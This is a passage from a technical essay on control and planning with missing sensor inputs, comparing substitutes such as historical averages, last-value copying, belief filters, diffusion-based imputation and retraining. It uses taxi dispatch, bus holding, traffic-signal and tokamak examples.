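Researchers who plan under uncertainty calculate the same two losses under other names. *Securing the Flow* (2026), which plans routes and storage for shipping energy, gives the usual definitions. The expected value of perfect information is the cost of the best plan made without foresight minus the cost with foresight, or 6 − 0 in the taxi example. The value of the stochastic solution is the cost of the plan based on means minus the cost of the best plan made without foresight, or 12 − 6. In the shipping problem, perfect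 information was worth 15.9 cost units, while planning on means added 787.4, which is only 1.35% of the total cost but about 50 times the loss from missing information.

Planning on means worsens results much more in some problems than in others. *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration under Load Uncertainty* (2026) is about choosing switch settings for local power networks. Among the ten cases solved to optimality, planning on mean loads changed energy losses by at most 0.0017%. In seven of the twelve networks tested, it led to exactly the same settings as planning on the full range of loads.

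At the other extreme, *A Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization Framework for Environmentally Sensitive Oil Spill Response* (2025) allocates clean-up resources in the Arctic. The plan based on mean values scored 1.47, and the plan based on all five scenarios scored 1.99, or 35% more. Perfect information would not have raised the score further, so the entire loss came from using mean values in place of the scenarios.

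### Bounds on the loss from trusting an estimate

*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on how much a policy can lose by treating an estimate as the true state in systems that do not meet the classical conditions. The estimate can come from any method, including a historical average. The bound applies to the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact, and a trained network only approximates that policy.

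Costs must be bounded, and both costs and dynamics must be smooth. If two states are close together, the same action must have similar costs in both and lead to similar distributions of next states. Let $\eta_t$ be the expected distance between the estimate and the true state at step $t$, for the least favourable history of observations. The policy's expected cost then exceeds that of the best policy with the same observations by at most $2\alpha_t$, where

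$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon_t + \sum_{\tau=t}^{T-1}\big[\delta_\tau\,\mathrm{Lip}(V_{\tau+1}) + \varepsilon_{\tau+1}\big]$$

The term $\varepsilon_t$ limits how much the estimation error can distort the expected cost of one step, and $\delta_\tau$ limits how much it can distort the prediction of the next estimate. $\mathrm{Lip}(V_{\tau+1})$ is the maximum rate at which the best achievable future cost changes with the state. If costs and dynamics change at most in proportion to the distance between states, halving the estimation error at every step halves the bound.

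The bound is relative to the best policy with the same observations, so it covers the loss from using the substitute but not the loss from missing information. In the taxi example, the average is always wrong by 6 customers, and each customer changes the cost by at most 3. The bound is therefore $2 \times 3 \times 6 = 36$, while the actual loss is 6. The bound is loose partly because it applies the higher cost of 3 to every error, including those that only leave cars idle.

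Bozkurt and colleagues also consider readings that are usually accurate but sometimes bad. If the error is at most $r$ normally and at most $R$ when a reading is bad, and the probability of a bad reading is at most $p$, then

$$\eta_t \le (1-p)\,r + pR$$

If errors are at most 1 in normal readings and at most 10 in the 5% of readings that are bad, the bound uses an error of 1.45. This requires the probability of a bad reading to be 5% regardless of what happened before. During an outage that is visible in the policy's inputs, that probability is 1, so the bound must use an error of 10. The 1.45 figure therefore applies only to scattered, unpredictable faults.

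Unstable dynamics make the bound much larger. Suppose the cost at each bus stop is the size of the deviation. Over ten stops, the general limit on how steeply future cost can change is 26 if deviations grow by 20% per stop, and 4.5 if they shrink by 20%. This limit does not include the effect of good control, which can reduce the true rate.

### When actions determine what the policy learns

Bozkurt and colleagues also note that a policy that treats estimates as exact never incurs a cost to get information. Suppose the taxi dispatcher can phone the harbour and learn the true demand at a cost of 2. Calling every evening would reduce the total cost from 12 to 2. But if the policy treats the estimate of 10 customers as exact, the call appears useless, so the dispatcher never makes it.

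Maynard-Zhang and colleagues study a system in which the policy gains information through its ordinary actions. The dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, but the action multiplies the signal in the next reading, so a small action produces a weak signal and an action of zero produces only noise. A policy that starts from an estimate of zero therefore takes no action and keeps its estimate at zero. Similarly, a taxi company that sends no cars to a district because its records show no trips there can fail to discover demand in that district.

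The outcome depends on how much information the policy's own actions bring back, which they measure by

$$q = \frac{A^2K^2C^2\bar\Sigma^2}{\sigma_z^2}$$

Here $A$ is the share of the state that carries over to the next step without control, $K$ is the size of the correction per unit of estimated state, and $C$ is the signal strength. $\bar\Sigma$ is the variance of the state without readings, and $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

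Suppose 90% of the state carries over without control and 50% with it. If $q$ is between about 0.13 and 0.75, the best policy's advantage over the open-loop policy grows in proportion to the running time. The advantage of the policy that treats its estimate as correct stays below a fixed limit in this range, but it also keeps growing if $q$ is above about 3.3 and the initial estimate is not zero. At very low values of $q$, no policy can gain more than a fixed amount from the readings.

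To prove the result for the middle range, the researchers constructed a policy that occasionally adds a deliberate push to its action when its estimate is small and its uncertainty is high. Each push worsens performance at first but improves the next reading. The theory covers systems with a single state variable and leaves some values of $q$ unresolved, including those between 0.75 and 3.3 for the policy that acts as if its estimate were correct.

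### Why forecast accuracy is the wrong target

In the taxi example, choosing the substitute by forecast accuracy would lead an operator to pick the worse one. The average of 10 has no bias and a mean squared error of 36. A constant reading of 16 is 6 too high on average and has a mean squared error of 72, but it halves the cost.

Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, examines how forecast errors affect the value that a controller expects from its chosen plan. If that value is linear in the forecast quantities, the error in it is

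$$r_h(a)^\top (Y - V)$$

where $Y$ is the true outcome, $V$ is the forecast, and $r_h(a)$ is the sensitivity of plan $a$'s value to each forecast quantity, given the history $h$. A large error in a quantity with zero sensitivity has no effect on the plan's expected value, while a small error can matter a great deal if the sensitivity is high.

Errors that cancel on average may therefore not cancel in the decision. In Preciado's example, two situations are equally common, and the forecast is as much too low in one as it is too high in the other, so it is unbiased overall. If a higher outcome makes the plan better in the first situation and worse in the second, the controller underestimates the plan's value in both. Checking the forecast separately in each situation would also reveal the problem.

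This is an error in the value of a plan, not the loss from choosing the wrong plan. If a forecast error lowers the expected value of every plan equally, the controller still chooses the right one. Preciado's experiments give no reason to prefer corrections that target the sensitive directions. On synthetic data, such a correction reduced expected cost by 2.6%, while a generic correction of the same size reduced it by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions. The sensitivity helps decide which errors to measure, but an ordinary improvement to the forecast may still work better.

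*How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated power grid with 118 connection points. When disturbances differed between locations, a source's effect on future cost mattered more than its variance in deciding where to place fast-acting equipment.

The bus-holding calculation is more sensitive to errors in some inputs than in others. An error of 15 people in the load changes the hold by half a minute and wastes 3.75 passenger-minutes, while an error of two minutes in the predicted gap to the bus behind changes the hold by a full minute and wastes 15 passenger-minutes. If errors of those sizes are typical, the agency would gain more from improving the arrival predictions than from counting passengers.

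### Checks before using an average

As a first check, the operator picks two actions that the policy might take and calculates how much their costs differ at a low, an average and a high value of the missing input. If the three differences lie on a straight line when plotted against the input, the average probably ranks the two actions correctly. Sending 10 cars instead of 16 changes the cost by −6, −6 and 18 when there are 4, 10 and 16 customers, so these differences do not lie on a straight line. Sending 10 looks cheaper by 6 at the average of 10 customers, but only 4 and 16 customers actually occur, and over those two cases sending 16 is cheaper by 6 on average. If actions have lasting effects, the costs should come from simulator runs long enough to include them.

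If overestimating and underestimating demand have different costs, the operator can shift the substitute away from the mean. *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting Through Dynamic Cost Asymmetry* (2025) calculates the shift that minimises expected cost for Amazon's last-mile deliveries, where forecasts were previously not deliberately biased towards either kind of error. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 10 cars and a standard deviation of 6, and each missing car costs 3 while each surplus car costs 1, sending about 14 cars minimises expected cost. Raising the policy's input to 14 works only if the policy then sends 14 cars, so the operator should test the resulting action.

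Hansen and Sargent describe a related adjustment for decision-makers who distrust their model of the system. These decision-makers keep the rule that would be best if the values were known, but apply it to a forecast from a deliberately pessimistic model instead of the mean.

When a decision depends on a threshold, it is important to count how often the true value and the average fall on opposite sides of it. Suppose a hospital faces two equally likely storms, one that floods the site to a depth of 2 metres and one that causes no flooding. A 1.2-metre barrier looks sufficient for the average depth of 1 metre, but the 2-metre flood would overtop it. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) tested plans based on average flood depths. With budgets of $300 million and $600 million, those plans could not reduce the impact of floods as much as plans based on all the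 scenarios.

Capacity limits can change both parts of the loss. If the taxi company has only 12 cars, the cost is 6 with live demand, 10 with the best fixed choice and 12 with the average. The loss from missing information falls to 4 and the loss from the substitute to 2, because the company could not fully respond to a busy evening even with live demand. More capacity can also reduce the value of information. In the hospital study, perfect information was worth $121 million with a budget of $50 million, but $10 million with a budget of $600 million. The operator should therefore repeat the calculation for each level of capacity it expects.

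A limit inside the system can also make the average misleading. Suppose a bus holds 70 people and the number wanting to ride is equally likely to be 20 or 80. The average of 50 would fit on the bus, but half of the buses leave 10 people at the stop.

Finally, the operator should check whether deviations grow when the policy stops responding to the input. If they do, comparing single decisions will understate the harm, so the operator needs to simulate a full outage and compare the result with that of a policy trained without the input. If both policies do equally badly, shifting or refining the average will not help, and the operator needs another source of information about the current state.

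## Estimates that use more than the average

When the harbour's demand feed fails, the taxi company still has the last count it received, the feeds from other districts and the past hour's pick-ups. A historical average uses none of this evidence. Methods that use it range from one line of code to a second neural network, and the more complex ones do not always perform better.

### Copying the last value

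The simplest alternative is to repeat the last reading that arrived. This needs no archive or model, and it works if the quantity changes little during the outage.

In the dispatch example, the harbour has 4 or 16 customers, an unserved customer costs 3 and an idle car costs 1. Suppose demand repeats from one evening to the next with probability 0.8. If the company copies yesterday's count, it sends the wrong number of cars on one evening in five. A mistake costs 36 if the company sends 4 cars to a busy harbour and 12 if it sends 16 to a quiet one. The average mistake costs 24, so copying costs an average of 4.8 per evening. Always sending 16 cars, the best choice for the full distribution of demand, costs an average of 6. If demand repeats with probability 0.6, copying costs 9.6, and the company should ignore yesterday's count. The two methods cost the same at a probability of 0.75.

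Copying the last count also becomes less reliable as an outage continues. Even if demand repeats with probability 0.8, a count from two evenings ago is right only 68% of the time, and copying it costs 7.7. The company should copy the last count on the first evening of an outage and send 16 cars each evening after that.

Copying the last value does far more damage if the policy's own actions change the missing quantity. On the bus line where deviations grow by 20% per stop, a bus one minute late gets a one-minute correction. If the reading then freezes, the policy repeats that correction at every stop, and after ten corrections the bus is almost 20 minutes early. With ordinary traffic disturbances of half a minute per stop, the standard deviation of the bus's deviations after a ten-stop outage is 13.8 minutes if the operator copies the last value and 5.6 minutes if the operator uses the historical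 average.

### Regression on the remaining inputs

If the harbour feed fails but the station feed works, the company can use past evenings with both readings to learn how the two vary together. The simplest estimate is

$$\hat x = \mu_x + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_z}\,(z-\mu_z)$$

where $z$ is the remaining reading, $\rho$ is its correlation with the missing one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. With more inputs, a table of covariances takes the place of $\rho$. For 30 districts, the company needs 30 means and 465 variances and covariances, and the same table serves every combination of missing feeds.

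If the relationship is linear, the typical error is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the error from using the average, where $\rho$ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the error by only 20%, while a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 56%. The method fails if the related feeds share a data link and go down together. It also misses a concert at the harbour, because the station looks normal that evening.

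Regression also requires the operator to know which readings are missing. *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes gaps with known locations from gaps with unknown ones, using a learned traffic signal whose detector overlooks some vehicles. If the locations are unknown, an imputation method has to check every place where a vehicle might be, which can add much more noise than filling known gaps.

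### Forecasts

A forecast also uses the order of events, such as recent trends and the policy's own actions since the last reading. It needs an unbroken record to learn from and, in a closed loop, a model of the actions' effects. On the bus line, a forecast that accounts for each correction prevents the runaway that copying causes. But after a ten-stop outage, the standard deviation is 5.55 minutes, barely below the 5.59 minutes with the average, because almost all of the deviation comes from traffic that no reading has captured.

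Like the historical average, an accurate forecast can still be a poor input to the policy. If demand at the harbour repeats with probability 0.8, using the forecast with the smallest squared error makes the policy send too few cars on most busy evenings. The resulting cost is 7.7, compared with 4.8 for copying.

### Several guesses instead of one

Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for the missing input, runs the policy on each and combines the results. It needs a probability distribution for the missing value, while the methods above need only a single estimate.

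How the operator combines the results matters as much as the samples. Suppose the company has no evidence about tonight and draws demands of 4 and 16 with equal probability. If it averages the recommended numbers of cars or picks one at random, the expected cost is 12, the same as with the historical average. It can do better by testing each number of cars against all the sampled demands and choosing the one with the lowest average cost. The expected cost is then 12 with one sample, 8.25 with five and 6.7 with ten, while the best possible cost is 6.

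An operator can do the same with a policy that scores every action, by averaging each action's score over the samples. But if the policy learned those scores with full information, averaging them amounts to assuming that the missing reading will be back at the next step. An action that would reveal the missing value therefore gets no higher average for doing so.

Chasalow and colleagues tested multiple imputation in their grid world of coloured squares. The agent starts in one corner of an 8 by 8 grid and earns 100 points for reaching an exit on the far side. It loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 10 for each step into water. The shortest route crosses a narrow bridge, but random wind and floods make that route risky. The state consists of column, row and colour. The agent had to learn the route while some readings were missing, which is harder than using a policy trained beforehand.

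The method keeps up to ten versions of the recent past. At each step, the agent fills in the missing components separately for each version, drawing values based on that version's previous state, the last action and whatever it can observe. It then finds the action that looks best under each version and picks one of these at random. All versions update a single table of action values, but each update has a tenth of the usual weight, so any one entry changes less when the versions disagree. The versions become identical again once the agent observes a complete state.

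The researchers hid readings in three ways:

- Each component went missing independently at the same rate.
- Readings went missing more often on dangerous colours. The rates were 10%, 20% and 30% on green, orange and red squares, or twice those figures, and the colour itself was either always visible or missing at the same rates.
- Fog in one corner hid 25% of readings, with 10% missing elsewhere, or hid 50% with none missing elsewhere.

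They compared multiple imputation with using a single imputed version, choosing actions at random, reusing the last complete state, reusing the last value of each component, and treating "missing" as a value. Each result is the average of five trials of 50,000 steps.

When few readings were missing, most methods performed about equally well. When more were missing, using ten versions gave the highest total reward, the fewest steps in water and the shortest paths. The improvement from one version to five was larger than from five to ten. Copying old values reduced the total reward only slightly but led to many more steps in water, so the agent could no longer navigate the bridge precisely.

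A single version beat the simple methods up to a missing rate of 40%, but its performance collapsed at higher rates. Chasalow and colleagues suggest that the variant that learns the grid's dynamics only from complete observations rarely had any data to learn from. If each component is missing half the time, only 1.6% of steps have complete readings both before and after. But ten versions with the same restriction still did well, so a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. A single version keeps only one guess and bases the next guess on it, which makes errors hard to undo.

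When readings went missing only in the fog, treating "missing" as a value worked at least as well as the ten-version method that also learned from its own guesses. That method did no better because it counted wrong guesses about the agent's location as evidence. The ten-version method still performed well when it learned only from complete observations, so an operator who uses imputed values should avoid training the imputation model on them.

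The experiment covers one small world, and the researchers report each method at its best settings, so the advantage may be a different size on a bus line or in a taxi fleet.

### Tracking a belief

A belief filter calculates the probabilities directly, using Bayes' rule to update them at each step. It needs a model of how the state changes and a model of how reliable each source is.

Suppose demand at the harbour repeats with probability 0.8 and the past hour's pick-ups correctly indicate tonight's demand five times out of six. If yesterday was quiet and the pick-ups also look quiet, the chance of a busy evening is about 5%, and the company should send 4 cars. In the other three cases the chance is at least 44%, and it should send 16. This rule costs 2.6 per evening, compared with 4.8 using yesterday's count alone and 4 using the pick-ups alone. If the company instead gave the policy whichever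 demand was more likely, the cost would rise to 4, because the company would send only 4 cars when the chance of a busy evening was 44%.

The filter works well only if both of its models are accurate. If the pick-ups stop carrying any information but the filter still treats them as 83% reliable, the cost rises to 5.4, and the company would do better to copy yesterday's count.

For linear systems with normally distributed noise, the standard belief filter is the Kalman filter, which moves its prediction part of the way towards each new reading. Suppose the bus line loses its exact readings, but drivers' phones still show the deviation with a typical error of one minute. The best filter moves 49% of the way, and the standard deviation of the bus's deviation is 0.99 minutes. Using the phone readings directly gives 1.14 minutes. With no readings, the standard deviation reaches 5.6 minutes after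 ten stops and keeps growing. Having a rough live source therefore reduces the deviation much more here than filtering its readings does.

If each of 30 districts can be busy or quiet, there are more than a billion possible states, so operators have to approximate the belief, for instance with a limited number of samples.

### Generative models and hidden offsets

A generative model learns to produce realistic data and can draw missing values that fit the available ones. Recent studies mostly use diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove random noise added to real data. To fill a gap, the network starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by the known readings. These models can represent several separate possibilities, but they need a large archive and more computing time than the other methods.

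Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, used forecasting to correct biased readings. Their simulated robots learned from recorded data with accurate readings. In the tests, an unknown offset shifted the readings by the same amount throughout an episode. For example, a robot in a maze received a reading several squares away from its true position. The offsets varied between episodes according to real-world time series, and the system had access to only some past offsets.

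The FORL method makes two estimates. A general-purpose forecasting model predicts the offset from earlier offsets. A diffusion model proposes candidate positions based on the robot's movements, which the offset does not affect because it cancels when one observed position is subtracted from the next. For example, if a robot moves north three times and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall, which leaves only a few possible places. For each coordinate, FORL chooses the forecast sample closest to one of these candidates.

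The table gives average scores over five time series. Higher is better, and 100 is roughly expert performance. The third column adds a model designed to remove noise from the readings.

| Task | No correction | Forecast | Forecast and noise removal | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| Small maze, four-legged robot | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 |
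| Medium maze, four-legged robot | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
| Large maze, four-legged robot | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
| Kitchen tasks | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

Every column used the same policy, so the differences come from the estimates. A poor forecast could be worse than no correction. With one time series, it reduced the score in the large maze from 16.2 to 2.4, while FORL reached 42.9. When no past offsets were available, the diffusion model alone scored about 150% more than the uncorrected policy and roughly matched the methods that used forecasts.

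Walls make the offset unusually easy to estimate in this problem, because they rule out most positions. A robot crossing an open field could make the same movements from almost anywhere, so its movements would provide little information about the offset.

### Traffic signals without sensors

The longest series of experiments on missing inputs is in traffic control. Mei and colleagues simulated 16 intersections in Hangzhou, 16 in a synthetic network and 48 in New York, and removed all sensors from 6.25% to 25% of the intersections. They estimated the traffic at an unobserved intersection as the average of its neighbours' readings one time step earlier. The table shows average travel times in seconds with a quarter of the intersections unobserved. In every row except the first, learned policies controlled the observed intersections.

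| Control at unobserved intersections | Hangzhou | Synthetic | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing, as at all others | 609 | 714 | 1,100 |
| Fixed timing | 396 | 574 | 1,013 |
| Adaptive rule with estimated traffic | 383 | 720 | 1,219 |
| Separate policies trained on estimates | 653 | 877 | 1,332 |
| Shared policy trained on real readings only | 332 | 661 | 415 |
| Shared policy also trained on estimates | 331 | 540 | 317 |

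Unlike the policies in the second row, those in the last row use estimates and share one network across all intersections, which Mei and colleagues note usually works better when there are many intersections. The strong results in the last row may therefore not be due to imputation alone. Testing a shared network with fixed timing at the unobserved intersections would separate the two effects, but the study does not include this test.

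The second and third rows give a cleaner comparison, because the observed intersections use the same type of policy in both. Mei and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule beat fixed timing on all three networks. With a quarter of intersections unobserved, it beat fixed timing only in Hangzhou. Estimates also became less useful when two neighbouring intersections both lacked sensors, since each then had fewer readings to average.

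In 2024, Chen, Jiang and colleagues, in *DiffLight*, trained a diffusion model on recorded traffic to fill gaps and predict the next few observations. A second network then chose the signal that would lead to the predicted traffic. They compared it with controllers that received averages from neighbouring lanes. On one Hangzhou dataset, the travel times in seconds were:

| Controller | No gaps | Half of readings missing | Quarter of intersections unobserved |
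|---|---|---|---|
| DiffLight | 284 | 305 | 302 |
| Diffuser | 290 | 314 | 329 |
| Decision Diffuser | 285 | 423 | 836 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 318 | 384 | 329 |
| Imitation of recorded actions | 342 | 357 | 355 |

DiffLight had the shortest times, but the gaps added fewer seconds to the imitation policy's times. DiffLight's lead therefore comes partly from being a better controller with complete data. DiffLight also trained on data with gaps, while the others trained on complete data, so the comparison does not isolate the value of its estimates. Decision Diffuser nearly matched DiffLight without gaps but failed badly with them. It fills the gaps, predicts future traffic from the filled values and then infers an action from that prediction, so errors accumulate.

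DiffLight did not always give the shortest travel time. On one dataset from Jinan with a quarter of intersections unobserved, its travel time was 342 seconds, compared with 292 for Diffuser. On the Hangzhou data, its travel time was still only 326 seconds with 70% of readings missing, but rose to 878 with 90% missing. Using ten noise-removal steps instead of 100 gave the same travel time in about a tenth of the computing time.

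In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a faster diffusion model in front of an existing controller, which they left unchanged. This reduced travel times by an average of 12.75% in simulations where whole groups of sensors failed. When they disabled six of the twelve channels in an hour of real roadside measurements, the model reconstructed much of the missing pattern. But they compared the result only with the unfilled data, a much weaker baseline than a historical average. Each estimate took about 28 milliseconds, fast enough for a controller that acts every second. A trial with real roadside equipment tested reliability and computing time, but not whether traffic moved faster.

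*HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate imputation step. Its controllers have a memory, exchange short messages with neighbouring intersections and learn with up to 40% of lanes reading zero for a whole simulated hour. In heavy traffic on a nine-intersection network in Hangzhou, the average travel time was 189 seconds with all readings and 208 seconds with readings from 40% of lanes missing. Fixed timing took 212 seconds, so the missing readings removed more than four fifths of the learned controller's advantage. On a larger network, the controller kept about two thirds of its advantage. Several other learned controllers with memory did worse than fixed timing or failed to learn at all. None of the controllers in the comparison used a separate imputation model, so the study doesn't show whether using one would be better.

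In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used ten road networks to test 18 remedies for differences between training and deployment. The best remedies generally estimated what had changed, such as the true vehicle count behind a noisy sensor, rather than trying to make the policy insensitive to the change. Failed lane detectors were an exception. They caused the smallest typical slowdown of all the sensor faults tested, and in some cases even the best remedy made traffic slower than no remedy. Each comparison rests on a single run, so chance may explain some of these cases. An operator should still test an estimator against no remedy.

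### Diminishing returns

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, give the strongest evidence against elaborate estimates. They removed 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 datasets and filled the gaps with the mean or by one of three more advanced methods. They trained three kinds of prediction model on the filled data and measured the accuracy of both imputation and prediction by $R^2$, the share of variance that an estimate explains.

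Better imputation usually improved prediction, but the gain in prediction $R^2$ was typically a tenth of the gain in imputation $R^2$ or less. For XGBoost, the strongest model, the ratio was about 0.025. When half the values were missing, a good method's imputation $R^2$ was roughly 0.3 higher than that of filling in the mean, and a gain of that size improved XGBoost's prediction $R^2$ by only about 0.0075.

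Adding a flag for each missing value made good imputation matter even less. The flags improved prediction even though the values were missing at random and the gaps therefore contained no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that flags help a model switch between treating a value as real and treating it as filled in. When high values were more likely to be missing and no flags were used, better imputation made two of the models slightly worse on average. A model can learn to recognise the mean as a gap because it is always the same number, whereas a realistic estimate looks like a real value.

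This is consistent with the large gains in the maze experiments because the two settings differ. The prediction models were trained on filled data and could learn how much weight to give the filled values. The maze policies were trained on accurate readings and used every estimate as if it were accurate, so errors in the estimates directly affected their actions. Errors can also build up from step to step in a maze, but not from row to row in a data table. Le Morvan and Varoquaux also did not test multiple imputation, so their results do not conflict with those from the grid world.

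If an operator can retrain the policy, a simple substitute with a flag is a sensible starting point, and a more elaborate method should be used only if it does better in a simulator. If the policy can't be changed, a better estimate is likely to be worth more, but it can't recover more than the remaining loss. At the harbour, the belief filter leaves a cost of 2.6 per evening, so even a perfectly accurate generative model is not worth using if it costs more than that to run.

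## Training the policy to work with inputs missing

When the harbour feed fails and the taxi company enters the average of 10, its policy sends 10 cars at an average cost of 12, although sending 16 would cost 6 on average. Suppose the company retrains the policy on evenings that include feed failures, with 10 entered each time. The harbour always has either 4 or 16 customers, so a reading of 10 always means the feed is down. The policy can learn to send 16 cars whenever it reads 10, which lowers the average cost to 6 without changing the substitute.

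### Why a constant can be enough

Josse, Prost and colleagues proved a general version of this result for prediction in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019). In one of their examples, an input $X$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the outcome is $X^2$ plus noise, and half the readings go missing at random. A model trained on complete readings learns $X^2$. If the operator enters the mean, 1/2, for a missing reading, the model predicts 1/4, but the best prediction is the mean of $X^2$, which is 1/3.

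Training with the gaps filled removes this error:

1. The operator replaces every missing reading in the training data with the same constant.
2. A real reading on a continuous scale almost never equals that constant exactly, so the constant identifies a gap.
3. At the constant, a model that minimises squared error learns the mean outcome for cases with a gap, given the other inputs. No prediction from the available inputs can do better.
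4. At every other value, the model learns the ordinary relationship.
5. In use, the operator enters the same constant, and the model gives the answer it learned for gaps.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a learning method flexible enough to find the best predictor for any data. It also assumes that the chance that an input is missing depends only on inputs that are always present. The constant substituted for a missing input doesn't have to be the mean, but it has to stay the same. If an operator updates the historical average every month without retraining the policy, the proof no longer applies, because the policy may treat the new average as a real reading.

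Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, extended the result to substitutes calculated from the other inputs, such as a separate average for each hour, and to readings missing not at random. They also showed when the method fails. When the input equals the substitute $\mu$, the trained model predicts

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{missing}] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=\mu,\ \text{present}], \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta}{\eta + p_\mu}$$

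Here $\eta$ is the probability that the reading is missing, and $p_\mu$ is the probability that a real reading is present and happens to equal $\mu$. All probabilities and means are conditional on the other inputs. The prediction is generally optimal only if $\alpha$ is 1, which means the model can tell a filled-in value from a real one.

Suppose the harbour feed fails on 20% of evenings, at random, and the company enters 4 instead of 10. Real readings of 4 occur on 40% of evenings, so $\alpha$ is only 1/3. One in six of the evenings with a 4, real or entered, is busy, and the best response to a 4 is still to send 4 cars. Sending 4 cars when the feed is down costs 18 on average instead of 6.

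The same problem affects any input with a limited number of values if the operator fills gaps with the most common value. Bertsimas and colleagues tested this on 41 datasets. With simulated outcomes, filling in the most common value gave less accurate predictions than treating "missing" as a separate category, but with real outcomes there was no clear difference. For numerical inputs, an elaborate imputation method gave little or no improvement over filling in the mean.

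In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021), Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues proved the most general result, which covers any number of missing inputs, any missingness mechanism and almost every smooth rule for calculating substitutes. With three inputs, each complete reading is a point in three-dimensional space. If one input is missing and the operator calculates it from the other two, the points lie on a surface. If two are missing, they lie on a curve. The surfaces for different missing inputs usually cross only along a curve, where almost no data points fall, so a point's position shows which input was missing.

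The exceptions are rules that make different gaps look the same. If the company fills a missing harbour count with the station's count, and a missing station count with the harbour's, two equal counts don't show which feed failed.

Le Morvan and colleagues also examined the prediction error when an unchanged model receives the best estimate of a missing value. For one missing input, this error is about half the second derivative of the model's response times the variance of the missing value. In the example with $X^2$, this gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac1{12} = \tfrac1{12}$, the difference between 1/3 and 1/4. Retraining can therefore reduce the error only slightly if the response is nearly linear or the estimate is accurate.

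### Limited data and repeated decisions

These theorems don't guarantee that a network of ordinary size will learn the right response from a realistic amount of data. In the example with $X^2$, the prediction has to be 1/3 when the input is exactly 1/2, but close to 1/4 when the input is slightly above or below 1/2. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so they learn such isolated jumps poorly.

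Another obstacle is that the policy may need a different response for each combination of missing inputs, and 30 district feeds have about a billion combinations. Le Morvan and colleagues point out that even if the outcome depends linearly on the complete inputs, filling gaps with a constant can make the best predictor a different linear function for each combination.

The choice of constant therefore matters again for a simple model. Bertsimas and colleagues analyse a linear relationship in which the highest values are always missing, and the best constant to substitute is the mean of those missing values. If a linear model receives the mean of the recorded values instead, it has an error that more data can't remove. A flexible model can remove that error but needs many more examples. For the passenger counter that fails on crowded trips, the corresponding constant is 43, the average load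 on trips without a reading, rather than the recorded average of 16.

The training data must also contain gaps like those that occur in service. Josse and colleagues treat a difference between the gaps in training and in service as a change in the data distribution, which their theorem does not cover. If a bus policy trains with each reading missing independently 20% of the time, any given ten readings in a row have about a one in ten million chance of all being missing, so the policy will learn almost nothing about a ten-stop outage.

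The theorems also concern single predictions. They compare a model with the best use of the current inputs, but a policy that acts repeatedly can also use earlier readings. In the harbour example, when demand repeated with probability 0.8 and there was no feed, using yesterday's count reduced the cost from 6 to 4.8. A policy's actions also determine which situations arise, so the training data change as it learns, and no theorem here guarantees that training will reach the best policy.

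### Leaving an input out

The simplest remedy is to train the policy without the unreliable input. The policy then cannot depend on that input, and nobody has to maintain a substitute, but the policy also cannot use the input when it is working.

The bus-holding policy in *From Observation to Intervention* is an example, since it receives no passenger figures, live or estimated. The method learns from records of buses running without any holding, so the researchers had to create examples of holds. If a bus took longer than average to reach the next stop, they treated the delay as the effect of a hold at the previous one. The length of this invented hold was

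$$\tilde h = \min\left(\frac{W}{\eta\,\sigma}\,\max(0,\ y-\bar y),\ W\right)$$

where $y$ is the travel time, $\bar y$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation on that stretch of road, $W$ is the longest permitted hold and $\eta$ is a tuning constant.

The researchers fitted a simulator to GPS data from a 43-stop loop in Chengdu during the morning peak. They trained the policy on 50 simulated peaks in which no buses were held, then tested it in the same simulator. The policy needed about 25% less holding time than a rule based on the gap to the bus ahead to keep the standard deviation of the gaps between buses at 120 seconds. It also roughly matched a policy that had the same inputs but learned by trying out holds in the simulator.

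The researchers then shifted the passenger arrival rate at each stop by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 passengers a minute. The two learned policies still achieved similar combinations of regularity and holding time. Learning from records without holds therefore remained competitive, but both policies lacked passenger data and could have deteriorated equally. It is unclear from the description whether the researchers retrained the policies for the new demand.

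The test was also fairly mild. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel across 43 stops and typically change the average arrival rate by only 0.03 passengers a minute. A busy day that raises demand at every stop would be a harder test. To measure the value of passenger counts, the researchers would need another policy that receives them. They would also need a different reward, because the current one penalises a minute of holding equally whether the bus is full or empty.

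### Input dropout on a tokamak

Input dropout keeps the unreliable inputs but hides some of them during training. In the tokamak controller that Sorokin and colleagues developed, 114 magnetic channels can go missing. The plasma current, 20 coil currents and 11 numbers describing the target shape are always present. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each simulated episode, hide each magnetic channel independently with probability $p$.
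2. Keep the same channels hidden for the whole episode, which lasts up to 1,000 steps, and replace their readings with the running mean.
3. Divide the remaining standardised readings by $1-p$, so that the total signal keeps the same expected size.
4. Train the policy as usual, without flags for the hidden channels.

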